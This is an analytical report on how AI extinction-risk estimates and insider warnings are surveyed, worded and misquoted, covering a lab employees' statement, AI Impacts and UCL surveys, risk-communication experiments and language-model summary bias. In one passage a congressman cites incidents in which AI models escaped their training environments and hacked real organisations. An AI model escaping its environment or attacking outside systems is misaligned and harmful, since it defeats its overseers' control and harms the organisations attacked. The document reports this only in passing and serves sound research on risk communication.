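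The views of the real signatories vary in a similar way. Hubinger, who puts the probability of extinction within a decade above 10%, signed the statement. So did Wolfe, who doesn't know his probability of literal extinction, and Amodei, whose 25% estimate was for things going "really, really badly". Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. Nobody could work out any of their estimates from the statement.

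The comments some signatories added vary just as much. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and concluded, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) noted that OpenAI researchers like him went further than the statement they had signed. Laura Weidinger of Google focused on governance and whether the technology serves the public interest. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms", which people with almost any estimate of the risk could want.

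Only 70 of the 1,134 signatories on the saved list, about 6%, had left a public comment. A reporter looking for a vivid line will understandably pick Gao's, but Gao was speaking for himself.

The statement shows that more than a thousand people at frontier labs, including several of their most senior scientists, were willing to endorse a warning that AI could outrun human control. That makes it hard to argue that only a few eccentrics inside the companies worry about this. It does not show how large the signatories think the risk is or whether they expect anyone to die.

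### How the statement was reported

Nolan (2026) gave the essentials in the first sentence of *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, writing that the employees want help building the tools to slow AI development "if it ever becomes necessary". She also correctly called them "AI workers" and "employees", since many are not researchers.

Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, leaves out a condition. The staff asked for the means to slow AI down if necessary. The article's text includes "if necessary", but anyone who saw only the headline would think that the staff of two leading labs had called for a slowdown.

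A post by the AI education company SmarterX quotes its founder, Paul Roetzer, as claiming that "all of these thirteen hundred plus researchers" see automated AI research advancing faster than they are comfortable with. The signatories didn't all endorse that view by signing, though many probably hold it. The saved list also includes a recruiter, a labour economist, a content producer and an account executive who sells to the public sector, so calling everyone a researcher makes the warning sound better informed than it was.

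On 4 August the US congressman Josh Gottheimer backed the letter in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), citing "serious warnings from the people building them". He correctly described the signatories as employees of frontier labs. He also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", pointing to recent incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped their training environments and hacked real organisations. The rules were his own proposal, but a reader could easily take them for the signatories' demand because he gave them as his reason for supporting the letter.

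### Larger surveys of AI researchers

Surveys with thousands of participants cover AI researchers in general rather than lab employees specifically. A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers in industry, academia and government, in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" The team's article, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, is titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*.

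The survey can show that existential risk is not most researchers' main concern, but not that they are unconcerned about it. A researcher may put a 10% chance on extinction and still worry most about disinformation, because disinformation is already here. Similarly, few homeowners would name fire as their main worry, though most pay to insure against it. The headline therefore makes the field sound calmer than the survey supports.

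The article also describes the participants as "those closest to the technology". Campaigners did much the same when they compared the conference authors in the 2022 survey to the engineers of a plane. Both sides evidently find it useful to present the people who build AI as agreeing with them.

Other surveys measure what researchers want to happen. In a 2025 survey covered by Tech Brew (2025), 40% of AI researchers disagreed with developing AI as quickly as possible, while 29% were in favour. Someone can oppose going as fast as possible and still be happy with the current speed, so this result doesn't show that four in ten want a slowdown, as a campaigner might report.

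A stronger claim appeared in November 2026 in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). According to its summary, more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favour "slowing or stopping frontier AI development". The summary doesn't give the number of respondents, so "more than half" could mean 13 people out of 25 or 2,100 out of 4,000. It also doesn't name the survey or explain how the organisers found the respondents or where they work.

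"Slowing or stopping" also combines two positions that may have very different support. The sentence would be true whether 48% wanted to slow down and 4% wanted to stop, or the reverse. Comparing the new figure with Tech Brew's 40% doesn't show that opinion has shifted in a year and a half, because rejecting maximum speed is a weaker position than wanting to slow down, and the participants may have been quite different people. A writer would also need to check that the survey included "the people building AI" before quoting the new figure as their view.

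## How question wording changes the answer

Two surveys that word a question differently usually also differ in their year, organisers and participants, so it is hard to tell how much the wording mattered. In October 2023, AI Impacts avoided this problem by randomly assigning people in one large group to different versions of a question. Random assignment makes the subgroups alike on average, so any difference between their answers must come from the wording or from chance, and chance explains only small differences when the subgroups are large.

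The 2,778 participants had published the year before in at least one of six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts reached took part.

### Four questions about catastrophe

Nearly everyone answered the long-run question from the 2022 survey, in which they divided 100% probability among five possible effects of high-level machine intelligence. The worst option was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

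Near the end of the survey, each participant also got a more direct question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in one of three versions. Two versions came from the 2022 survey. The general version gave the cause as "future AI advances", and the control version gave it as "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third version was new and added the words "within the next 100 years" to the general version. The medians and means below come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), and the shares from the journal article by Grace and colleagues.

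| Question | Answers | Median | Mean | Share giving 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run effect "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| General version | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Control version | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| 100-year version | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

A reporter can therefore choose between averages of 9% and 19.4% from the same survey. Well under 2,778 people answered each direct question, because AI Impacts gave the general version to about half the participants and each of the others to about a quarter.

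*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of advanced AI, gives the result as "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years". The number and the time horizon are right, but the question also covered disempowerment, and the median answer was 5%. A reader will probably think that the typical researcher put the risk of extinction alone at 14.4%, almost three times the typical participant's estimate for extinction or disempowerment.

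Grace and her colleagues make a small mistake in describing their own figures. Their abstract correctly says that between 38% and 51% of participants gave "at least" a 10% chance to such outcomes, but the body of the article says that 41% to 51% gave "greater than" 10% on the direct questions. The second wording can't be right for the control version, where the median answer was exactly 10%. If 51% of people had answered more than 10%, the median would have been higher.

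The journal article came out in October 2025, but the two surveys it reports took place in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, so its numbers look newer than they are. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, whose subtitle includes the words "sooner than we thought", has since reported the results of AI Impacts' 2024 survey. Anyone who quotes the 2023 figures should therefore give their year and not present them as what researchers think now. The page introducing the 2024 results calls that survey the largest of its kind at the time, although the 2023 survey had 1,198 more participants. Someone probably copied the description from the year before.

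### Why the narrower question drew higher answers

As in 2022, the question about humans failing to control AI had a higher median answer than the general question, even though it covers only some of the ways AI could cause a catastrophe.

Rounding again makes the gap between the medians look large. On the general version, 47% of people answered 10% or more, compared with 51% on the control version, so a difference of about four percentage points was enough to double the median.

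Small groups were a reasonable explanation for the difference between versions in 2022, when only about 150 people answered each one, but they are a weaker explanation for 2023. The 2023 means, which don't jump between round numbers, differ by 3.2 percentage points. With groups of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred. The means also differed in the same direction in 2022.

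The wording therefore probably had a real but modest effect. The most likely reason is the one AI Impacts suggested for 2022, that naming a cause makes an outcome easier to picture. In an experiment published in 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some people how likely it was that a flood somewhere in North America would drown more than 1,000 people that year. They asked others about such a flood caused by an earthquake in California. People gave the earthquake flood a higher probability, although it would also count as a flood in North America. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have a similar effect, because it suggests how the outcome could happen, while "future AI advances" leaves readers to imagine that themselves.

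Each person in the AI survey saw only one of the direct questions, so the contradiction is between the groups' answers, not within any one person's.

### Two answers from the same people

The gap between the long-run question and the direct questions was bigger. Participants gave an average of 9% to an extremely bad long-run effect, but about 16.6% when they later answered one of the three direct questions. Chance differences between the groups can't explain this gap, because nearly all participants answered both kinds of question.

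The long-run question drew lower numbers, although one might expect higher ones because respondents were told to assume high-level machine intelligence. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* noted that such answers could be consistent if some participants think severe disempowerment would be good. A few AI researchers do seem to hold that view, but it would take many of them to explain a gap of this size.

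The answer format is a more likely cause. People who have to divide 100 points among five outcomes see four alternatives to disaster, whereas the direct questions mention only the disaster. Neither format is obviously better. The five options remind people that things could go well, but may also encourage them to give every outcome a few points.

Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean only from 16.2% to 14.4% and left the median at 5%. Participants may think that most of the danger will come within that time. The LessWrong commenter found it far-fetched that much of the risk lies more than 100 years away, and most researchers might agree. But many participants may instead have given their usual number for AI catastrophe and paid little attention to the deadline. If so, asking about the next 20 years might also have drawn answers not far below 14%, and dividing such estimates into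 a risk per year would make little sense.

### Every task or every job

AI Impacts also asked when machines would match people, and the answers differed by decades depending on the wording. It asked most participants about high-level machine intelligence, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". It asked others about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions were about what will be possible, not what employers will adopt.

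Jobs consist of tasks, so full automation (machines can do every job) should become possible no later than high-level machine intelligence (machines can do every task). But the combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, a difference of 69 years. The gap was also more than 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possible explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so those asked about jobs may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. Some people may have considered whether firms would actually replace their workers, despite the instructions. People asked about jobs had also just considered when machines would replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and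 had named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. They most often picked one in computing or mathematics, close to their own field.

Thinking of specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off, but in the control version of the extinction question, a specific cause seems to have made the event more believable. So one can't assume that adding detail to a question always moves estimates in the same direction.

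Answers also depended on whether participants were asked for a date or a probability. Half gave the number of years until the milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. A consistent person would give matching answers to both questions, but the 50% point for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the first group's answers and 34 years away in the second group's.

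| What people forecast | What they filled in | Even odds by |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do every task | Years | 2040 |
| Machines can do every task | Probabilities | 2057 |
| Machines can do every task | Both groups combined | 2047 |
| Machines can do every job | Both groups combined | 2116 |

Over a year that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the combined forecast for every task moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047. Replacing "task" with "occupation" moved the forecast later by more than five times as many years. A writer who compares a forecast about tasks from one survey with a forecast about occupations from another could easily mistake the difference in wording for a large change in opinion.

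AI Impacts calculated the 2047 date by fitting a curve to each person's three answers and averaging the curves. The date is also often mistaken for a median, the year by which half of researchers expect such machines. Suppose three researchers put the chance of such machines by 2047 at 90%, 40% and 20%. Their average is 50%, although only one of the three thinks the machines are more likely than not by then. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls, so another analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

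None of these dates is a deadline for catastrophe. "Researchers see a 5% chance of extinction by 2047" would combine the 5% from a question about risk that had no deadline with the 2047 from a forecast of what machines will be able to do.

### One in 20 or one in 15 million

The largest known effect of wording on extinction estimates was found in an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked 912 college graduates, who stood in for the general public, how likely humanity is to go extinct by 2100. Their median answer was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

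The institute then asked people from the same sample in a different way. It gave them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give each risk as a "1-in-X" chance. The median for extinction from any cause fell from one in 20 to one in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. A journalist could quote either number as educated people's estimate of the risk of extinction.

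The experiment changed both the examples and the form of the answer, so it can't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show that the lower number is what the graduates really believed. One in 15 million would make the end of humanity this century 50 times less likely than the lightning death in the example. Superforecasters, people who are unusually good at predicting world events, had put extinction by 2100 at 1%. The graduates' first answer was five times that, and their second was 150,000 times lower. The examples may well have pulled people towards tiny numbers, just as a percentage scale pulls them towards whole numbers. Perhaps most of the graduates had no settled estimate before they were asked.

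AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that AI researchers' 5% also stands for something far smaller. Katja Grace argues that a person who believes in a one-in-a-million risk would round it to 0% or 1%, not to 5%. The graduates' median was also 5% before it collapsed, which weakens this argument. She has better evidence from researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, whose estimates were similar to the other researchers' or somewhat higher. If the wording effect is strong, people who keep meeting examples of rare events should give lower estimates over time. She also notes that, as far as she knows, only one experiment has found the effect.

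AI Impacts could test whether the 1-in-X format changes researchers' answers by giving it to a random half of its next participants. Until someone does, the existing experiment is a good reason to distrust the public's percentages, but a weaker reason to distrust those of researchers, who handle probabilities at work.

In some surveys, respondents don't give probabilities. In 2022, 327 researchers who work on language technology said whether they found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". According to Grace and colleagues, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed. The 36% is a share of people and can't be converted into a probability, because one person may call a 1% risk plausible and another may require 20%. Such a war might not kill everyone, so "a third of researchers fear extinction" would also misstate the outcome.

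### The one thing that most worries you

The University College London team asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and 3,718 people replied in June and July 2024 (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). The team sorted the replies into 51 categories and put 3.4% of them, about 126, under existential risk.

The 3% are the AI researchers who named the apocalypse as their main worry, and others may worry about it too. Shortening this to "only 3% of AI researchers worry about the apocalypse" would therefore be wrong. The same reasoning would imply that only 11% worry about malicious use, the most common answer, and only 1% about fraud or about harm to the environment.

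In the survey, the same researchers also ticked negative effects of AI on a ready-made list, and cybercrime was among the top three. In their open replies, security accounted for 1.2% and fraud for 0.9%. The question format explains the gap, because a list reminds people of worries they would not have thought of first, while an open question mostly collects what is on their minds. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has surveyed the public about such threats, likewise describes open comments as better at picking up what is "top of mind".

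AI Impacts' participants rated eleven worrying scenarios one at a time, so they did not have to choose between them. Deepfakes and other false information ranked highest, with 86% calling them a substantial or extreme concern. But each scenario got that rating from more than 30% of participants, including one in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe. The two surveys reached different people, but the difference in format probably explains most of the gap between 3% and more than 30%.

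The 3.4% also depends on how the team sorted the replies. It put 4.0% under "alignment and control", 2.0% under "advanced AI", 1.6% under "safety" and 1.0% under "disempowerment". AI Impacts' direct questions combine disempowerment and extinction, but the team separated them. A reply could belong to up to three categories, so adding the figures could count some replies more than once. Together the five categories cover between 4% and 12% of replies, and some of those replies are too vague to count as fears of catastrophe.

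O'Donovan and his colleagues write in their abstract that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risks, which is a fair if slightly loose summary. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's article on the survey goes further in a subheading: "What worries AI researchers? Not human extinction." The qualification comes too far down the article. Its author, Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, concedes there that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI.

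The London team objects that AI Impacts treats researchers as forecasters and leaves little room for other ways of thinking about risk. That is a fair criticism of the extinction questions, but it overlooks the eleven scenarios. AI Impacts replies that the London survey had a response rate of only 4%, while the London team gives 7.6%. Both numbers can be right, because 7.6% of the 99,516 people invited started the survey and 4.3% ended up in the final analysis.

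The two surveys' results conflict less than their headlines do. In London's survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks. In AI Impacts' survey, 68% thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, though many of them still saw some risk of disaster.

### What a report of a survey figure should include

A reporter could fit most of the necessary details into one sentence: "In a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, 1,321 AI researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance that AI ever causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment." This gives the year of the answers, the organiser, the number and kind of people who answered that question, the statistic, the time horizon and the full outcome. If there is room for a second sentence, it should add that 15% of those contacted took part and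 that a version of the question about losing control drew a median of 10%.

Any quotation of the 38% figure should include its threshold of "at least 10%" and the assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist. A quotation of the 2047 forecast should specify that the milestone is every task, not every job, and that the date is an average of people's forecasts. The London figure should appear with the words "the one thing that most worries you", because without them readers will mistake a ranking for a measure of how many people are worried.

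A reporter who is very short of space can cut the response rate before the outcome or the time horizon, since readers who know exactly what people estimated can look up the rest. Online, the reporter can also link to the questionnaire so readers can quickly check the exact wording.

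## Experiments on how risk messages change in retelling

An estimate can also change when someone repeats it after the survey or interview. Psychologists and health researchers have studied how people repeat and read claims about risk, mostly with messages about chemicals, medicine and tobacco. They found that both people and language models alter such messages. None of the studies here followed an AI estimate from its source to a headline, so it is only an inference that those estimates changed in the same way.

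### Passing a warning along a chain

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, ran a version of the game of telephone with 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, a widely used but controversial antibacterial agent. That person then discussed the chemical freely with a second person, who discussed it with a third, and so on.

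The team transcribed the conversations and identified 61 separate pieces of information in them. In one typical chain, 30 came up in the first conversation, 13 of those reached the second, and three reached the end, all distorted. People along the way added seven more, two of which also reached the end. Across all the chains, after the first few steps, a piece of information had about a 20% chance of disappearing at each retelling, so about half would be lost after three retellings.

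Warnings lasted longer than reassurances. In the team's fitted curves, the number of sentences critical of triclosan fell to about 24% of its starting level by the tenth position, while the number of favourable sentences fell to about 11%. A conversation that began evenly balanced would by then be more than two-thirds negative.

Participants' prior views seem to have influenced how they retold the message. People who considered triclosan more dangerous tended to drop reassuring sentences and add alarming ones. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the team used views that participants reported after their conversations, which may have shaped those views. Participants started out fairly worried about chemicals in food and cosmetics, averaging about 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a less worried group might not have made the message more alarming. In the team's computer simulations, the message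 drifted towards the group's existing views, becoming more reassuring when people were unworried.

This could help explain why reports of AI estimates err in both directions. But the participants relied on memory, while a reporter can copy a post word for word. Moussaïd and colleagues found that every kind of information they coded disappeared at about the same rate. They had no separate category for deadlines or conditions, so their experiment is not evidence that these are especially easy to lose.

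Other experiments found that reassurance can spread better than warnings. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments*, participants could send their neighbours signals of safety or danger. Safe signals spread faster than danger signals, even when a simulated disaster was coming and the safe signals were false. In another experiment, *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger*, false safe signals spread further than warnings in the first round, but warnings spread further after that. Players chose between fixed signals, so these results show which messages people pass on but not how they reword them.

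### What people mean by "can" and "could"

Most of the September 2026 headlines used "could". Teigen and Filkuková studied the related word "can" in *Can > Will* (2013). In four experiments, they showed people a range of outcomes and asked them to write natural sentences about it. When shown that laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery "will" last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but "can" last 3.5.

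In a fifth experiment, people took "can" to mean that something is possible, but they also tended to think it probable. A speaker may therefore use "can" for an extreme outcome that is rare and leave the listener expecting it to happen, even though neither has misused the word.

*Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a later review by Teigen (2022), reports that people also choose extreme values for "could", "may" and "possible". They gave 3.5 hours as a "possible" battery life even when only 5 to 10% of the batteries lasted that long. This fits how AI researchers use "could" for extinction, the most extreme outcome they discuss.

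The fifth experiment was about "can" and "will", so it is less clear that readers of "AI could kill us all" will think extinction likely. *How much are readers misled by headlines* (Fradera, 2017) summarizes research at Cardiff University in which people rated how strongly headlines implied that one thing causes another. They read "can" as a strong claim, but treated "could", "might" and "may" as interchangeable and much weaker, no stronger than a statement that two things are associated. People were rating causation rather than probability, so these results don't contradict the battery experiments. They suggest, though, that results for "can" may not apply to "could".

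An experiment with real warnings found little difference even for "can". *Textual health warning labels on snus (Swedish moist snuff)* (Nilsen, Friborg and colleagues, 2018) compared tobacco labels stating that the product "can damage" health with one stating that it "damages" health. Earlier work by Teigen, a co-author, implied that "can" would make the damage seem more severe but less likely.

Neither effect was statistically significant among the 196 participants in the first study. A combined score for severity and likelihood over ten years was somewhat higher without "can" (4.94 versus 4.37 on a seven-point scale), but the one-year score was not clearly different. A second study with 423 people found no difference between the labels, though the team calculated that it had only a 17% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

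The team then showed participants all the labels together and asked which was most alarming. Most chose one that mentioned cancer, but 17% chose "damages" and under 2% chose either of the labels with "can". People may notice this difference in wording when they compare versions side by side, as a fact-checker does, but miss it when they see only one, as most headline readers do.

The topic may matter too. *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, by Filkukova and Teigen, reports five experiments on cosmetics, drugs and other products. People thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than a product's intended benefits.

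### The same probability in other words

Teigen also describes an experiment about Marianne, a fictional migraine patient considering a new treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Yet people understood both phrases to mean a probability of about 30 to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

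A reporter can therefore change the impression an estimate makes without changing the probability. Stating the probability as a number doesn't fully prevent this. In another experiment, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt, while those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow down. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 15% could truthfully say "more than 10%" or "less than 20%", but "more than 10%" would probably sound more worrying.

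Speakers also soften bad news out of politeness. Doctors may call a tumour "possibly" malignant when they think it probably is, according to the research Teigen reviews. Patients often recognise the softening, but those who take the word literally will underestimate the danger.

### Headlines that affect readers of the whole article

Wilkins and Chen both gave the correct details below a misleading opening or headline. Whether that is enough depends on what readers remember. Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (2014), using headlines that were misleading but not plainly false.

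According to Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory*, 51 Australian undergraduates read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths from natural disasters. Each story described a small recent rise within a larger long-term fall. Students who saw a headline about the rise answered 46% of the later questions correctly, compared with 58% for those whose headline described the fall. The difference is 12 percentage points, or about a fifth of the higher score, though the article calls it "12 percent worse".

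The students' conclusions were more accurate than their memory. Lumley (2014), in *How headlines sometimes matter*, quotes a New Yorker account in which readers of the factual stories noticed that the headline didn't match the article and corrected for it. With opinion pieces, the headline affected their reasoning. After a headline suggesting that genetically modified foods are dangerous, readers predicted far higher health costs than the evidence in the article justified.

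If this applies to AI coverage, a correct figure in the third paragraph of a news story will help people who read that far, though they may not remember it. A misleading headline on a column, such as Forlini's, could do more lasting harm. Both conclusions are based on a small group of students reading about other subjects. Many people also never reach the third paragraph. A 2026 paper on clickbait, *SHOCKING! College professor reveals hidden secrets of news headlines. Can you guess?*, cites an earlier finding that only 40% of news readers go beyond the headline.

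One recent experiment concerns AI, though not extinction. In *Media amplification, model source cues, and expectancy violation* (2026), coverage that emphasised the risks of using generative AI for health advice made people consider it riskier than coverage emphasising the benefits did. The experiment measured readers' reactions, but nobody was asked to repeat the message.

### Exaggeration in press releases

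Exaggeration sometimes starts in the press release, before journalists write about the research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011 with the original journal articles and 668 news stories. Depending on the type of claim, between 33% and 40% of the press releases went further than the journal article.

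*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table gives the share of news stories that exaggerated, first when the press release did and then when it did not.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger or more direct advice | 58% against 17% | 49% against 60% |
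| Claiming a cause when the study found only a correlation | 81% against 18% | 82% against 16% |
| Applying animal or laboratory results to people | 86% against 10% | 72% against 9% |

The pattern held for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. The team suspects its definition of exaggeration was at fault, because it included sensible advice that journalists sometimes add, such as not to eat too much chocolate.

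Fradera misquotes one of these figures by leaving out a condition. He writes that 81% of news articles on correlational studies exaggerated, but that was the rate only among articles whose press releases had exaggerated. The rate for all articles on correlational studies was 39%. He also reports a reanalysis that counted only differences readers would notice and found exaggeration in about a fifth of the articles.

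Claims in press releases and news may be correlated only because an exciting study might tempt both press officers and journalists to exaggerate. To test whether press releases influence the news, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019), in *Claims of causality in health news*, ran a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. For a random selection, they suggested wording that better matched the evidence, added a statement about what the study could prove, or did both. They then examined 2,257 news items.

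Headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time when the team had set out to correct the press release's claims and 52% when it had not. The effect is small, partly because many of the other press releases were already careful and press offices could reject the team's suggested changes. The gap is larger, 60% against 32%, when the press releases are sorted by their final wording, but this comparison is not randomized. When a press release included a statement about what the study could prove, only about 20% of the news items had one too, compared with none when it did not.

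Careful press releases didn't get less coverage in the trial. The two British studies of university press releases likewise found no clear evidence that exaggeration increased coverage, but Bratton and colleagues cite a Dutch study in which exaggerated press releases were 1.5 times as likely to make the news. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) reports a decline in these overstatements, possibly because British press officers responded to the criticism.

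When health headlines misstate a study, they usually overstate it. In *Causal interpretation of correlational studies*, Buhse, Rahn and colleagues (2018) checked 176 headlines on a news site for German doctors and found that 45% were stronger than the study's conclusions and only 5% were weaker. Reporters often softened what Coxon and Hubinger said, so the pattern in medical news may not explain AI coverage well. Those reporters also had the original posts. In AI coverage, the closest parallel to a medical press release is probably an early report by another outlet, like the Axios story that Raw Story retold.

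### Summaries by language models

Software now writes some of these accounts. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the scientific texts they were based on. They looked for three ways of broadening a result:

- turning a finding about particular participants into a claim about a whole category of people or things
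- putting a past result into the present tense
- turning a description into a recommendation

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such broad claim. So did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of the same abstracts and 89 of those by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Telling models to avoid inaccuracies generally raised the count, to 80 for ChatGPT-4o. Claude was the exception. Its summaries did not differ significantly from the originals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's count fell from 31 to 24 when the researchers asked it to be accurate.

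The team also compared the models' summaries of full medical articles with summaries by human experts. The models' odds of making a broad claim were almost five times the experts'. But the experts were writing for other doctors, and a marketing department might have made broad claims more often. All ten models date from March 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

A study found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two specific doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people. Llama's description of it as "an effective and safe treatment option" for them left out the doses and the 26 weeks, which resembles what happened to the AI estimates.

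A claim can become broader in retelling without becoming more frightening. The OECD's AI-generated entry on Coxon's resignation was vaguer and calmer than the original posts. This is only one case, and nobody has shown that the model that generated the entry does this regularly.

### Which changes the studies can explain

The table matches the findings to the six kinds of misquotation. It omits the headline experiments because they help explain why an error stays with readers, not how it arises.

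| Change | Closest finding | How well it fits AI estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Moussaïd and colleagues: details become distorted and warnings outlast reassurances | Partly; they didn't test whether one harm turns into a worse one |
| Horizon | None of the studies here tests it | Unexplained, apart from the single dulaglutide example |
| Condition | None of the studies here tests it | Unexplained; lost caveats about causes are the nearest parallel |
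| Certainty | Sumner and colleagues and Bratton and colleagues: claims about causes become firmer; Teigen and Filkuková: listeners may take "can" to mean "probably" | Best supported, though mainly for claims that become stronger |
| Holder | Peters and Chin-Yee: findings about participants become claims about everyone of that kind | Fits "AI researchers believe", but not one employee's view becoming the company's |
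| Statistic | None of the studies here tests it | Unexplained, including confusion between a median and a threshold share |

The gap in research on time horizons is a problem because changing "within the next decade" to "by 2030" was one of the clearest errors of September 2026. Researchers could study such errors cheaply by starting new retelling chains with Hubinger's sentence, which states an outcome, who holds the view, a minimum probability and a time horizon. They could then record which of these four elements participants change first. Half the participants could keep the text in front of them, as reporters do, to show how much of the distortion comes from memory.

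## Whether an insider's estimate is evidence of the risk

Even if a reporter quotes Hubinger's ">10% within the next decade" word for word, readers won't know whether to believe it. Shendruk, who misdated the figure, thinks they should ignore it. She calls it "a hunch with a percent sign" and argues that it gets its force from the speaker's reputation, not from data. She draws on the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue this more fully in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024).

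### How to convince a sceptic

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments acting on forecasts of extinction, but not to researchers or companies making them. They argue that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so anyone who uses a probability to justify a restrictive policy must be able to defend that probability to a sceptic.

The usual way to defend an estimate is to count similar past events, called a reference class. Car insurers do this when they price a policy from the accidents of similar drivers. For AI, forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely developers are to build superintelligence or lose control of it. Counting the deaths AI has already caused wouldn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential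 risk estimates are so uncertain*, the trend would probably imply a tiny chance of extinction, but it would cover only today's technology.

A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but these estimates give no information about whether people would lose control of it.

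Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record may not support their estimate of AI catastrophe, because skill at one kind of question need not extend to another. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, few people would believe them.

They add that one can barely tell from a track record whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for the first to be 95% likely to score better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

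Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck affects their scores much more than the small difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the first rule, including about 1,000 on events with a true probability below 1%. About 1,000 shared questions in total would be enough to identify someone who never gave a probability below 10%. A long enough record can therefore identify people who habitually exaggerate small risks, but probably no AI researcher has one, and it would still cover other subjects.

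### Probability as a degree of belief

A probability can state how strongly someone believes something, as well as summarise past events. A researcher who puts extinction at 10% considers it about as likely as drawing the one red ball from a bag of ten. Lawyers make the same kind of judgement when they tell a client that a case has a 30% chance of success, although no court has heard one quite like it.

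The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), accused Narayanan and Kapoor of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how people should hold and revise degrees of belief. The accusation is mostly wrong, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that unique events can have probabilities. They argue that the probabilities given for AI catastrophe are too poorly supported to guide policy.

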